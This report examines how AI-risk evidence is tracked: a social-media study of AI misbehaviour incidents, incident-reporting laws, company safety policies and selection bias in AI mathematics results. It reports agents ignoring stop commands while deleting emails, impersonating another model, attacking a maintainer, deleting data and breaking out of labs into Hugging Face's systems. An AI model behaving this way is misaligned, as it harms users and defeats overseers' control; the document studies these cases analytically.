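The search looked for posts containing a word for AI, a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. It returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, reduced these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then examined each remaining post, including its images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9.

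A post scored 3 if it offered some evidence but an innocent explanation was at least as likely. It scored 4 if the behaviour was unusual but the evidence was incomplete, the context was unclear or ordinary explanations remained plausible. A 5 required a clear transcript or screenshot, and misalignment or concealment had to be more plausible than an ordinary error, though the behaviour could still be minor or the evidence partial. A 9 required unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour. The team told the model to choose the lower score when it was uncertain.

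The team found 895 posts that scored at least 5 and removed duplicates, which left 698 incidents. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails despite repeated commands to stop. In another, a user asked an agent to start a different AI model, and the agent failed to do so, then pretended to be that model for seven hours.

The number of incidents depends heavily on the threshold of 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. A threshold of 6 would have produced 182 incidents from the same posts. In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it.

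Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm was minor or reversible. They also acknowledge that incompetence might explain some of the worst cases, such as deleted databases, better than scheming does.

### Removing duplicates

The team removed duplicates in three stages. Software first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which turned 895 posts into 809 groups. It then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the posts fell within 60 days of each other and the summaries were at least slightly similar. This left 690 groups. Finally, the team checked every group of three or more posts and corrected the software's mistakes, which brought the total to 698. (The paper describes this check as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.)

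The largest group contained 112 posts about one event, in which an agent built with the OpenClaw software tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta. Counting posts instead of events would have made this case an eighth of the total. The AI Incident Database also lists it as a single incident, number 1542. The event happened in February, but the database didn't add it until sometime between May and July.

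That leaves 783 posts for the other 697 incidents, so at most 86 of them can have more than one post, and at least 611 rest on a single post. Most of the counted incidents therefore each depend on one person's account, usually with a screenshot.

Software can also merge events that should stay separate. It grouped six posts about Claude deleting data, which described six different users' losses over 67 days, because each post met the criteria for a match with another in the group. The team separated them, and also split five grouped posts about Replit, a coding platform, into five incidents, which was probably too many. By the paper's descriptions, two of the posts concern one deleted database, two concern one erased codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. *Fortune* appears to have covered the database deletion in July 2025, months before the study period began.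 Errors like these may change the total by only a handful, but they are a reason to record the date of an event separately from the date of a post about it.

### How well the scores agree

To choose a scoring model, the team had two experts score 52 posts using the same rules. The experts' agreement was 0.70 on quadratic weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure penalises large differences more than small ones. After discussing any scores that were more than two points apart, the team averaged the experts' scores and compared nine language models with those averages. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, at 0.77.

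This doesn't show that the model judges better than an expert, because an average of two people's scores contains less random error than either person's own and is therefore easier to agree with. The team also picked the best of nine models using the same 52 posts on which it reported that model's result, which probably inflates the result slightly.

False alarms are a bigger concern. If one in 1,000 of the posts that passed the first filter wrongly scored 5 or more, about 183 of the 895 reports, a fifth, would be false. A test on 52 posts cannot detect an error rate that low. The team also chose those 52 partly to include examples of each behaviour, so the test is weak evidence of how accurately ordinary posts were scored, and those made up almost all of the material. Experts could estimate the share of false alarms directly by examining a random sample of the 895.

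### What explains the rise

Incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days of the study to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, from about 31,000 to 53,000, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. Chance is not a plausible explanation for so large a difference. Daily incident counts grew by about 47% a month. After the team adjusted for the volume of both kinds of post, its estimate is roughly 27% a month.

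The comparison shows that a general increase in talk about AI misbehaviour cannot account for the whole rise. If people had only posted more of the same material, incidents would have grown about 1.7-fold too. Growing dislike of AI cannot explain the whole rise either. But both baselines measure what people post, and several other changes could have made incidents grow faster than posts.

One possible explanation for the rise is the spread of agents, which can do things like delete files that a chatbot that only answers questions cannot. If the use of agents grew fivefold while the use of chatbots stayed the same, incidents could grow fivefold with little change in the overall volume of posts, even if no model had become more likely to disobey. More users would have the same effect if the new users mainly used agents. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, a month into the study, and OpenAI,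 Anthropic and Google all released new models that could act as agents before the study ended. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list these launches and accept that wider use might explain the rise.

People may also have changed what they post. If they learned that a screenshot attracts more attention when it shows the whole exchange, an event that would have scored 3 in October could score 5 in March. The share of posts reaching the threshold rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, and a change like this could raise it even if AI systems behaved the same way. Publicity can have a similar effect. The Yue case occurred in the last month of the study, and removing duplicate posts about it does not remove posts by people it prompted to describe their own experiences.

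Faked screenshots are harder to assess. The team told the model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but a competent forgery could still pass. Fakes would exaggerate the 4.9-fold rise only if their share grew, because a constant share would inflate the first and last months by the same proportion. Links to conversations on a chatbot company's own website are much harder to fake, so a useful check would be to count those alone and see whether they rose as quickly.

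Later figures make the trend less clear. The Loss of Control Observatory, which continues this monitoring, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to the newspaper Eastern Eye. If the July figure was only a little over 300, the daily pace was about the same as in February and March, so the apparent trend depends on whether July is compared with June or with March. The Observatory may also have changed its methods between these months. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes heavy publicity about uncontrolled agents in July. News of the breach at Hugging Face became public on 16 July, so users may have been more willing to post about their own agents in the second half of the month.

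### Why a count is not a rate

A count of incidents is the product of several quantities, most of them unknown:

incidents counted = *U* × *r* × *p* × *d*

Here *U* is the number of times people use agents, *r* is the share of those uses in which an incident occurs, *p* is the chance that the user posts evidence of it, and *d* is the chance that the search finds the post and the model accepts it. Only *r* describes how the systems behave.

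The published figures are consistent with either a rise or a fall in *r*, because they require only that the growth factors of all the quantities multiply to 4.9. If use doubled, posting became one and a half times as likely and detection stayed the same, *r* rose by a factor of 4.9 / (2 × 1.5), or about 1.6. If use grew fivefold and nothing else changed except *r*, then *r* fell by about 2%.

Turning the count into a rate requires a measure of *U*. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the missing figure as the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. In practice, this might be the number of agent sessions a month for each model, broken down by the agent's permissions, since an agent that can only read files has fewer ways to cause trouble than one that can delete them. Public substitutes, such as downloads of agent software, are much cruder because many people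 download a program and hardly use it.

AI companies and cloud providers have the necessary data. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which is based partly on 14 expert interviews, notes that many of the most revealing records are private, including logs of how customers use the models. Even if the companies published monthly totals, analysts would have to estimate *p*. A developer could avoid that problem by checking a random sample of sessions. If it examined 100,000 sessions and found 20 incidents, the rate would be 2 in 10,000, however often users posted about them.

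The OECD instead divides the number of incidents by the total number of AI-related news events. In a January 2026 presentation, the OECD (2026) said that incidents were increasing in number but remained stable as a share of these events. Its website now says that the share has gone down. Using this share is a sensible way to correct for the growth in news about AI, but it does not measure how risky AI is to use. For example, a week of articles about a company's stock-market launch would lower the share even if AI caused as much harm as before.

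The raw count is still useful for some purposes, such as deciding how many investigators to hire. If people use agents twice as much and incidents double, the agents are no less reliable than before, but there is twice as much damage to repair. A researcher asking whether new models are more deceptive needs the rate instead.

### News reports and social media

The counts draw on different material and grow at very different speeds.

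| Count | Source of reports | Who classifies them | New entries per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | International news | Language models | About 29, roughly half of them hazards |
| AI Incident Database | Mostly news, through submissions and editors' research | Human editors | About 1.6, May to July 2026 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Posts on X with an image or chat link | Language models | About 4.6, October 2025 to March 2026 |

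News outlets prefer events that are new, emotionally powerful or clearly harmful. A database that relies on the press is therefore likely to include a death linked to a chatbot, but usually not an agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a folder, unless the victim is well known, as Yue was. Journalists' interests also change. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, some a declining share and others only intermittent attention. The count for a theme can therefore fall because editors have lost interest in it, even if the harm continues.

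X has almost the opposite bias. Its users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts, who notice when a coding agent exceeds its permissions and know how to document it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they counted. But they searched only X, which they expect to under-represent consumer chatbots and the use of AI in healthcare, education and government. Confidentiality rules may also prevent employees from posting transcripts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count.

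Bollinger and colleagues rate user-posted transcripts as more valuable than incident databases for detecting loss of control. Shaffer Shane advised them on the research, so this is not an independent endorsement. For scams, wrongful arrests and robotaxi crashes, X posts chosen for signs of scheming are of little use, and news-based databases are much better.

Comparing the overlap between the databases, as is done to estimate what a search missed, would not reveal the true total either, because most entries in the AI Incident Database are not about scheming. Legal duties to report serious incidents could eventually add cases that neither journalists nor social media users would publicise. For now, if an agent altered records in a hospital whose staff could not share screenshots, the case would probably not appear in any of these counts until a patient went to court or to the press.

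## Recording changes in law and company policy

Since January 2026, developers of the most powerful AI models have had to report certain serious incidents to the state of California, whether or not a journalist or a user notices them. A reporting law changes what evidence will exist next year, and people who track AI capabilities without recording such laws may not know why new reports have appeared or old ones have stopped.

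Company decisions belong in the record because they can reveal what a developer believes about a model that outsiders cannot test. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra. The company had concluded that Astra reached a critical threshold in OpenAI's safety rules and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. A pause delays a company's work, so it is harder to dismiss as publicity than a statement that the model is powerful.

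### What an entry should contain

A useful entry records who acted, what stage the measure has reached, whether anyone can enforce it, which companies and models it covers, when it takes effect, and what evidence it will add or remove. The table gives this information for California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks.

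| Field | SB 53 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | California's legislature and governor | Anthropic |
| Stage | Enacted 29 September 2025 | Adopted by the company |
| Binding force | Law, with civil penalties | Voluntary |
| Scope | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Anthropic's own models |
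| In force from | January 2026 | 24 February 2026 |
| Effect on evidence | Adds public safety documents and confidential incident reports | Adds regular risk reports, removes a promise to pause |

The last field takes the most thought to fill in. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A pause would have shown outsiders that this had happened, and continued training suggested that Anthropic thought its safeguards were adequate. Without the promise, outsiders can infer much less from continued training.

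The scope of a measure can also go out of date. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning. If developers build equally capable models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law, and a tracker will lose the reports about them. California's Department of Technology must review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

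### Archives of laws and company documents

The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) is one of the main public collections of AI laws, regulations and standards. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, runs it with Purdue University. CSET counts more than 1,000 documents in the archive and is bringing in teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University to expand it. Analysts screen and summarise each document and tag it by theme, then a second editor checks it.

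AGORA's entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the bill's full text, a summary and 16 tags for governance strategies. The dates at the top are when the bill was proposed and enacted, so anyone tracking the law has to look elsewhere for the date it took effect. The summary and tags are marked as still awaiting review by the second editor.

MIT's governance data is easier to connect to other evidence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lets users filter laws by legislative status, sector, stage of an AI system's life and the risks they address. In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) describe a tool that shows the laws on a given risk next to incidents in which that risk caused harm. They acknowledge that the governance data leans towards US sources. MIT's team now also works on AGORA, so neither collection is an independent check on the other. The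 OECD's database of national AI policies has wider geographical coverage and includes strategies and spending programmes as well as laws, but it depends heavily on governments for its entries.

Law firms publish narrower lists. Steptoe's federal tracker, updated in December 2025, sorts bills by subject and gives their sponsors and status (Steptoe, 2025). It lists only one law as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, so anyone who counted every listed bill as a policy change would mostly be counting proposals.

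Company policies need a different kind of tracker, because a company can rewrite its rules without a vote or a public hearing. The research group METR keeps an index, *Published company policies*, that lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Five of them date from February to July 2026, so a yearly check would have missed most of the changes. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for version 3.0, a much larger rewrite.

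The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, tracks changes in company policies through its Watchtower and checks whether companies follow them. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, that rating meant OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and the company had not put them in place. OpenAI disputes this. A tracker should record such a case as an allegation, and change the entry only if a regulator or court rules on it or the company concedes.

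### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

SB 53 makes some evidence public. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures, so one company's report may be hard to compare with another's. Companies can also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed.

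In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal for both kinds of report. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 Cal OES will produce an annual report with anonymised totals.

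The first real test of the incident rules came in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A state official said at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that those did not trigger the law either.

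Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* how such a serious breach could fall outside the definition. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably involved this kind of deception outside such a test, but they doubt that it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They also object that a company often can't tell whether a case meets these conditions without the kind of investigation a report is supposed to prompt.

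If California's first annual report lists no incidents, that will be weak evidence that none occurred, because developers could have had several breaches like the one at Hugging Face and correctly reported none of them.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents in the same words as California's law, so an event that one law doesn't cover will probably not be covered by the other two. New York sets a shorter reporting deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so reports under it are unlikely before then.

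Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and the Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for lesser harms. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a deadline of five days, so an event like the one at Hugging Face fits the European rules more easily than the Californian ones. The AI Office has to protect confidential information in the reports, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission share it with other countries under confidentiality agreements. A government tracker might therefore have access to reports that an independent one does not.

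### When a new rule breaks a series

California may soon widen its definition. In November 2026, a report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommended expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

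Suppose California received two incident reports in 2027, widened its definition of an incident, and received 30 reports in 2028. A chart of the totals would show a fifteenfold rise. If only three of the 30 would have qualified under the old definition, the comparable rise is from two to three. The state could avoid this confusion by publishing totals under both definitions for at least a year after the change. Outsiders could not work out the total under the old definition themselves, because the annual report will contain only aggregated figures.

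A shorter deadline can also briefly distort the figures. For example, companies might discover ten incidents every 30 days and always use the full time allowed. If the deadline drops from 15 days to three, they will spend the first month reporting the last incidents covered by the old deadline as well as most of that month's new ones. That adds 12 days' worth of incidents, so the total will be 14 instead of ten, then return to ten the next month.

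A change in law can also stop reports from reaching a state. SB 53 lets California designate federal rules that are at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows those rules counts as complying with the state law. The federal rules do not have to require a report to California. If companies switched to them, the number of incidents reported to California could fall to zero even if just as many occurred. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have gone further by overriding state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

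A tracker should mark on each series' chart the date of any change in definition, deadline or scope. It should also note when more companies come under a rule. If a fourth developer passes SB 53's computing threshold, reports may increase by a third even if the number of incidents at each company stays the same.

### Three bills before Congress

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but by early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals for regulating frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

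The bills would produce different evidence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. A capability tracker would therefore learn the most from the SAFE AI Act, particularly about unreleased models.

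The new version of the FRONTIER Act is formally the least advanced of the three proposals because it is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one with a Republican backer. The original version had more Republican support in July, when Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored it, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so a tracker should list the two versions separately and not count support for the original as support for the new one.

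Recent experience suggests giving all three a low weight. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three other proposals that month with no timetable for a vote. Bills that Congress has not passed also lapse when its two-year term ends at the start of January 2027, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them.

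When a bill would take effect matters as much as how likely it is to pass. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though its emergency powers to halt a model would begin much sooner. Even if Congress passed the Act immediately, its main provisions would not apply until June 2028, so it would add almost nothing to an assessment published in 2027.

An executive measure may produce evidence earlier than any of the bills. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. They also say the MONITOR Act formalises what the Trump administration already does. A tracker that recorded only legislation would omit both the deadline and the existing practice.

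Proposals show what worries politicians, but several can stem from the same few events. Newsom's recommendations and OpenAI's call for a tougher SB 53 both followed the summer's breakouts. Those incidents are already in the record, and the political response to them is not further evidence of what the models can do.

### What a company's decision reveals

When a company tightens its safeguards, it may have found that its model is dangerous, or it may only have failed to show that the model is safe. Anthropic activated stricter protections, known as ASL-3, in May 2025 because its tests for biological weapons risk were inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had also supported a long laboratory trial, but that the results were ambiguous and that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The entry for ASL-3 should read "Anthropic could not rule out the risk",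 which is a weaker claim than saying the model can help someone build a weapon.

When a company loosens a policy, the change is harder to interpret. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Someone who saw only the change might suspect that Anthropic had built a model that would have required a pause under the old policy.

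Anthropic gives other reasons. It found its capability thresholds too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, considered the political climate hostile to regulation, and thought that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, and that this situation had not yet arisen. By Anthropic's account, the company changed the rule in anticipation of more capable models, and the old rule had not yet required it to stop.

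Critics care less about the reasons than about the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless. That last view goes too far, since Anthropic did put the ASL-3 protections in place as its policy required. But the critics have a good case on the pause commitment. A promise that a company withdraws before it becomes burdensome is a poor guide to what the company will do when it matters, and trackers should give similar promises from other developers less weight too.

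Version 3.4 keeps a conditional form of the pause. Anthropic will delay development if it has or will soon have a model that can automate its research, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. These conditions will be hard for outsiders to check because they depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

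Under the new policy, Anthropic also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. Such an analysis would be valuable evidence about an unreleased model. The absence of one is less informative, because Anthropic decides whether a model meets the description.

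These promises remain voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under the law. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements partly in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anyone tracking only the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy could miss a change to the rules that California can enforce.

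## Selection bias and the missing failures

The reporting laws in California, New York and the EU cover accidents and security breaches, but they don't require anyone to report that a model tried a task and failed. Researchers usually write about it when their model proves a theorem, and tend to move on when it produces nonsense. Anyone who reads only published results will therefore see a much higher success rate than the real one, even if every published result is correct. This is a form of selection bias, which occurs when some results are more likely than others to reach the analyst.

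### How reporting changes the success rate

Let *s* be the true success rate, *a* the share of successes that people report and *b* the share of failures that they report. The success rate among reported attempts is then

apparent rate = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

Suppose an AI system solves 1.5% of the problems people give it, and they report 90% of the successes but only 1% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 150 succeed and 135 of those become public. The other 9,850 fail, and about 98 of those become public. Someone who collects every public report will find a 58% success rate, almost 40 times the true rate.

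A more thorough search would not help, because this analyst has already found everything that is public. The analyst also cannot calculate the true rate from the apparent rate of 58% without knowing how many times more likely people are to report a success than a failure. In the example, that ratio is 90. If it were 10, an apparent rate of 58% would mean a true rate of 12%, and if it were 1,000, it would mean a true rate of 0.14%.

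Trends are just as hard to interpret. If the share of problems the system solved rose tenfold to 15%, its apparent success rate would rise from 58% to 94%. If the system didn't improve but people reported one failure in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the apparent rate would still rise to 93%. Developers who publish only their best benchmark scores create the same problem.

A single verified success still proves that a task can be done, whether it took one attempt or 10,000. But more attempts require stricter verification. If 10,000 attempts produced 150 correct proofs and referees wrongly accepted one in 200 of the other 9,850, they would accept about 49 bad proofs, and about a quarter of all accepted proofs would be wrong. Mathematicians can largely avoid this by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Someone still has to confirm that the statement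 in Lean is the one mathematicians care about.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed more than a thousand problems, often with a cash prize. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them on a website, which listed 1,217 problems by September 2026, 652 of them unsolved. Hobbyists and AI companies use the collection as an informal test of mathematical ability. The test is uneven because some problems are central to a field and others were obscure until Bloom listed them.

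The label "open" is also less definite than it sounds. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) write in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that it roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems on the site that mathematicians had already solved. According to Scientific American, the work began with a mathematician named Sawhney, who had been using ChatGPT to check the literature and then worked with Mark Sellke of OpenAI to look for more lost solutions. The finds were useful, but they were evidence that the model could search the literature. An analyst who counted every problem that moved from "open" to "solved" as a new proof would have wrongly included these ten.

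Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, later started a public list of AI contributions to the problems. By its count, AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, but Scientific American reports that most of this help was literature search. The list is a record of successes, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that negative results rarely get published while positive ones go viral.

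Reported successes may also need reclassifying. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an unsolved Erdős problem, number 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The status of problem 281 is less clear. Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof perhaps the most unambiguous case of an AI solving an open problem, and found it "rather different" from earlier proofs. Feng and colleagues nevertheless mention it among results that turned out to be already in the literature, while their table still counts it as an autonomous solution.

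Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tried to record the failures too. Their database, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, logs attempts by leading models, mostly GPT-5.2 Pro, on Erdős problems and on questions from the site MathOverflow. The Decoder reports success rates of one to two percent on the Erdős problems, with the successes concentrated among the easier ones. The example above uses the middle of that range, 1.5%, but its reporting shares are invented.

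The database is also incomplete, because volunteers decide which attempts to submit. "Solved" means only that the model's answer includes a claim to have solved the problem. Community reviewers can then add a label, such as "known" for an existing result or "technicality" for an answer that fits the wording but misses the intended question. A count of "solved" entries that ignores these labels is a count of claimed solutions, whether or not they are correct or new.

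### From 700 problems to five new solutions

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. They reported on every stage of the attempt.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered potentially correct | 212 | 30% |
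| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 | 0.7% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 were valid only under an interpretation that Erdős did not intend, which often made the problem trivial. Of the remaining 13, eight already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found five of those solutions and worked out the other three independently. Of the five new results, two were complete solutions and three each settled one part of a multi-part problem. The team's experts thought none of the five deserved its own research paper.

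The team spent the most time checking whether each solution was new and answered the intended question. It counted nine new solutions at one point, but the number fell to five as the mathematicians searched the literature and consulted outside experts. Quanta Magazine later reported four new solutions and nine old ones.

A press release about this study could truthfully have given the success rate as 31.5% (63 of 200), 6.5% (13 of 200) or 0.7% (5 of 700). The last figure best measures how often Aletheia solved an open problem for the first time, but it may be slightly too low. Aletheia's checker rejected 488 answers that the mathematicians did not grade. If 1% of those were right, Aletheia had about five more correct answers.

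A second DeepMind team ran an agent on 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and researchers had already translated into Lean, and announced in May 2026 that the agent had resolved nine. Lean confirmed the proofs, but some of the statements were parts or variants of the same problem. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that the nine belong to seven problems, only four of which the agent unambiguously resolved. The success rate is 2.5% when counted by statement and lower when counted by problem.

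### Announcements without a denominator

The most impressive results of 2026 came from inside AI companies. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. Mathematicians regarded this as the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and its significance doesn't depend on the model's success rate.

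In August OpenAI published ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as "a selection" but does not give the number of problems the model attempted. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour from a mathematics blog that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. If the number was 50, the rate was 20%. A tracker should record the rumour as hearsay and leave the success rate blank, since the ten results are equally good evidence of what is possible either way.

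OpenAI was more open in October, when it released a large batch of results alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which gave statistics on the number of problems attempted and estimates of the computing power used. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the total at 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%. The two rates are comparable only if the problems were equally hard and success was defined the same way.

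### FrontierMath Erdős

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao objected that evidence of this kind had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Companies announced their successes but not their failures, and often left out the cost and the amount of human help. It was also unclear how much of a solution the model could have taken from existing work. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Erdős to remove as many of these uncertainties as possible and to compare different models on the same problems.

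The set of problems was fixed in advance. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his site, looking for the most interesting and difficult. A human who settled any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. To score, a model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean. It works without human help or internet access, but has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture and may spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it.

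A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős dated to 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. This cost $405. Astra could exceed the limit because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used an older model's lower rates. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and left the result out of the score. A company choosing one success to announce might well have picked this one, and a rule set in advance prevents that kind of selection.

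Astra's 3% average combines very different success rates on individual conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which they report separately. Counting every attempt, Astra solved one of the original two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. It solved Erdős's early problem in two of four attempts, and two more conjectures in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at another 56. On this evidence, Astra is reliable on a couple of the problems and has almost no chance of solving most of the others. A lead of two problems over the other models could by itself be luck, but Astra's repeated successes make that less likely.

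### Why 3% is a lower bound

A fixed budget makes models comparable, but some problems cost more to solve than the budget allows. Three of the five conjectures that Astra solved at least once never cost less than $363 to solve. Solving all five cost more than $220,000 across all attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

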